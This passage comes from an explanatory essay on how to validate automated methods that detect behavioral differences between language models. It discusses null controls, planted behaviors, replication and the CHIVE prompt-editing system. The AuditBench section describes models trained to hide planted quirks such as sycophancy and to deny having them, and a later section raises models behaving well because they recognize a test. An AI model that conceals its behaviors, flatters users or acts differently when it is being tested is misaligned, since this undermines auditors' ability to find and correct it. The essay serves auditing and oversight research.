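Another experiment shows why they are not enough. The paper trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and labeled each feature with the next word, or part of a word, that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. The descriptive test accepted a label if that word was more than four times as common as usual. It rejected all 16 null features, which included random directions and scrambled copies of real features.

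The paper then removed accepted features from the model one at a time. If a feature has a specific role in predicting its labeled word, removing it should hurt predictions of that word more than other predictions. Removal had this effect for 45% of the 405 features the paper could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity but different labels. The labels therefore carried real information, but over half of the features failed a test of the role a reader might infer from their labels.

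Some of those failures may be due to the removal test itself. When the paper tried the test on directions that should affect the chosen word, it detected 90% of them in the smaller of two models, where 40% of the labeled features passed, but was unreliable in the larger one. A different test, which activated features where they are normally silent, supported 65% of them. The paper also acknowledges that it used few null examples and chose them itself, so a test that rejects them may not reject others.

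The company has the same problem if its verifier rates longer answers as more cautious. Its null controls can all produce no false positives while "B is more cautious" passes because B's answers are longer. A consequence test could measure whether people who read B's answers are more likely to say they would see a doctor.

### Planting behaviors

Null controls can't show what a procedure misses, since a procedure that never reported anything would pass all of them. The company needs data with planted differences to measure what the procedure misses.

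Tamkin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on Clio in 2024. They generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. However, a system could be 95% accurate overall and still misclassify every conversation in a category that makes up 5% of the data. Artificial conversations on assigned topics are probably also easier to sort than real ones.

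The planted personas in Pope and colleagues' test were easy to detect because they affected so many answers. *AuditBench* is harder. It includes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviors and then trained not to admit to it. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, need the right prompt. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates one model at a time and ends with ten guesses. A run counts as a success if any of them is right.

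With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool uses a second model to write varied openings of texts, which the target model then continues. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was only 22.2%.

Success with ordinary chat varied widely between behaviors. The agent succeeded in 60 of 64 runs on models that withhold information to protect animals, but in only 17 of 64 on models that defer to users who are wrong. Sometimes it asked generic questions that didn't bring out the behavior. It also misread good evidence. Summaries of one model's conversations directly described its enthusiasm growing as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

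These success rates are a poor measure of false discoveries. A run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success, even though 90% of its claims are false. A guess scored as wrong may also describe a real quirk that Llama had before anyone planted a behavior in it. Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than those that emerge on their own, in which case the true miss rate would be higher.

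Google DeepMind's team tested its diffing agents on conditional behaviors, such as replying in French when the prompt has fewer than 30 words. The team gave the modified model its hidden instruction only when the condition held, because even an unused instruction can change a model's answers. The agents were better at identifying the behavior than the condition. In one test, the modified model indented Python code differently when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported the change in indentation but not its connection to animals.

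A hypothesis that leaves out the condition under which a behavior occurs may fail on held-out prompts even though the behavior is real, because few of those prompts may meet the condition. The agents, like Kempf and colleagues' methods, also missed the assumption that users are women, but the other differences the agents reported held up in spot checks.

The company can plant differences of a known size in its own data. For example, it can sample A twice, have a language model rewrite 5% of the second set so that those answers no longer recommend a doctor, and label that set "B". Suppose it does this for 20 behaviors, the describer proposes 12, and ten of the 12 pass the test. The procedure finds half of the behaviors, with a 95% interval of 27% to 73%. Eight of the ten misses occurred because the describer never proposed the behavior, so a larger held-out set would help little. The company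 should have the describer read more answers instead.

### Repeating the work with other prompts and models

Replication checks a study's actual findings, and nobody knows in advance which of them are true. A hypothesis that passed by luck will usually fail on new prompts, but some true ones will fail as well. In an earlier example, the company reported 25 uncorrected findings, nine of them false. If it repeats each test on new prompts with 80% power, about 13 will pass again, nearly all of them true. Of the 12 that fail, about three will be true.

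The new prompts should come from a different source. In Madras and colleagues' replications, the same model wrote both sets of prompts, so a misleading result could have appeared in both.

Testing on new prompts does not correct the verifier's errors. Using a different verifier can reveal errors that only the first one makes, such as incorrectly labeling B's bold headings as warnings, but not errors that both make.

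A second describer is mainly useful for estimating what the first one missed. Two describers that read the same discovery answers may report the same chance pattern, so their agreement is weak evidence that a hypothesis is true. But the overlap between their validated lists gives a rough estimate of the total number of behaviors, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose, after merging duplicates, the first list contains 30 behaviors, the second contains 24, and 18 appear on both. The second describer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the behaviors, there are 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 in total. The two lists cover 36 of them, so about four are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because describers tend to overlook the same subtle differences.

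### Changing the prompt to test a cause

The describer might write that B hedges less because a user writes informally. Held-out answers can confirm that B hedges less in reply to informal prompts, but people may write informally about easier subjects, which could also explain the difference. The company can test this by asking the same question in a formal and an informal tone and checking whether B hedges less in reply to the informal one.

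Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe CHIVE, a system that runs such experiments automatically.

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviors that occur in at least 30% of them. For each behavior, it writes a yes/no question that can identify it in a single answer. The wording of this question then stays fixed.
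3. An agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually in 10 to 15 experiments. After each edit, the target model answers 30 more times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the fixed question to every answer.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, from 1 to 10. The evaluation data includes only investigations that score at least 8.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only one of 30 answers. If the names made no difference, a difference this large would occur about once in 100 billion tries. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also led to the error.

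For its evaluation data, CHIVE counts an edit as changing the behavior if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by 15 or less. If a behavior occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it, the measured rate will still move by 50 points or more about once in 7,000 tries with 30 answers before and 30 after the edit. With ten answers before and ten after, this will happen about once in 24 tries. Karvonen and colleagues used ten answers for cheaper training data, as did *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which ran CHIVE on another model. That much noise may be acceptable in training data, but not in a report about a particular behavior.

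CHIVE also measures the original rate on the same 30 answers it used to flag the behavior. A behavior with a true rate of 20% has a 13% chance of appearing in at least nine of 30 answers, enough to meet the 30% minimum. Its measured rate would then tend to fall after any edit, even one that has no effect on the behavior. The 50-point threshold protects against this error, but a company looking for smaller effects should sample fresh answers to the original prompt.

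CHIVE completed 1,408 investigations of Gemma, which produced 4,433 claims about whether a particular edit changes a behavior. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims with vague causes and kept 1,637, half true and half false. An agent then ran each experiment again, and 88% of the claims replicated. The researchers also removed edits that had changed more than one thing, which left 1,294 claims.

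Karvonen and colleagues treat only these measured outcomes as ground truth. They expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, even though a judge approved them. They also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help another agent predict which edits will change a behavior. The agent predicted no better with any of the three tools than it did from the conversation alone, which is a good reason to run the edit before believing a claim about what causes a behavior.

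### Which hypotheses a prompt edit can test

Editing a prompt can test a hypothesis about the effect of something in it, such as the user's stated profession, the tone of a question, or a line in the developer's instructions. The edit must change little else, and the behavior must be common enough to measure. If B discourages a visit to the doctor in 2% of its answers to a prompt, it takes roughly 300 answers to each version of the prompt to show that an edit stops this.

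Editing prompts can show when B hedges more than A, but the cause of the difference lies in how the company made B rather than in the prompt, and testing that cause requires making another version. Claims about a model's unstated reasons are even harder to test. An auditor might suspect that B behaved well because it recognized a test. Removing the signs of a test from the prompt may also change the task, so a change in behavior wouldn't show whether recognizing the test was the cause. Karvonen and colleagues cite this kind of claim as an example of one that may have no clean experiment.

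Thirty answers to one edited prompt support a claim only about that prompt. To claim that an informal tone generally makes B hedge less, the company should write each of its 500 held-out questions in both tones and collect one answer to each version. Someone should check that the two versions of each question ask for the same thing. The company can then test the 500 pairs of answers as it would for any other hypothesis.
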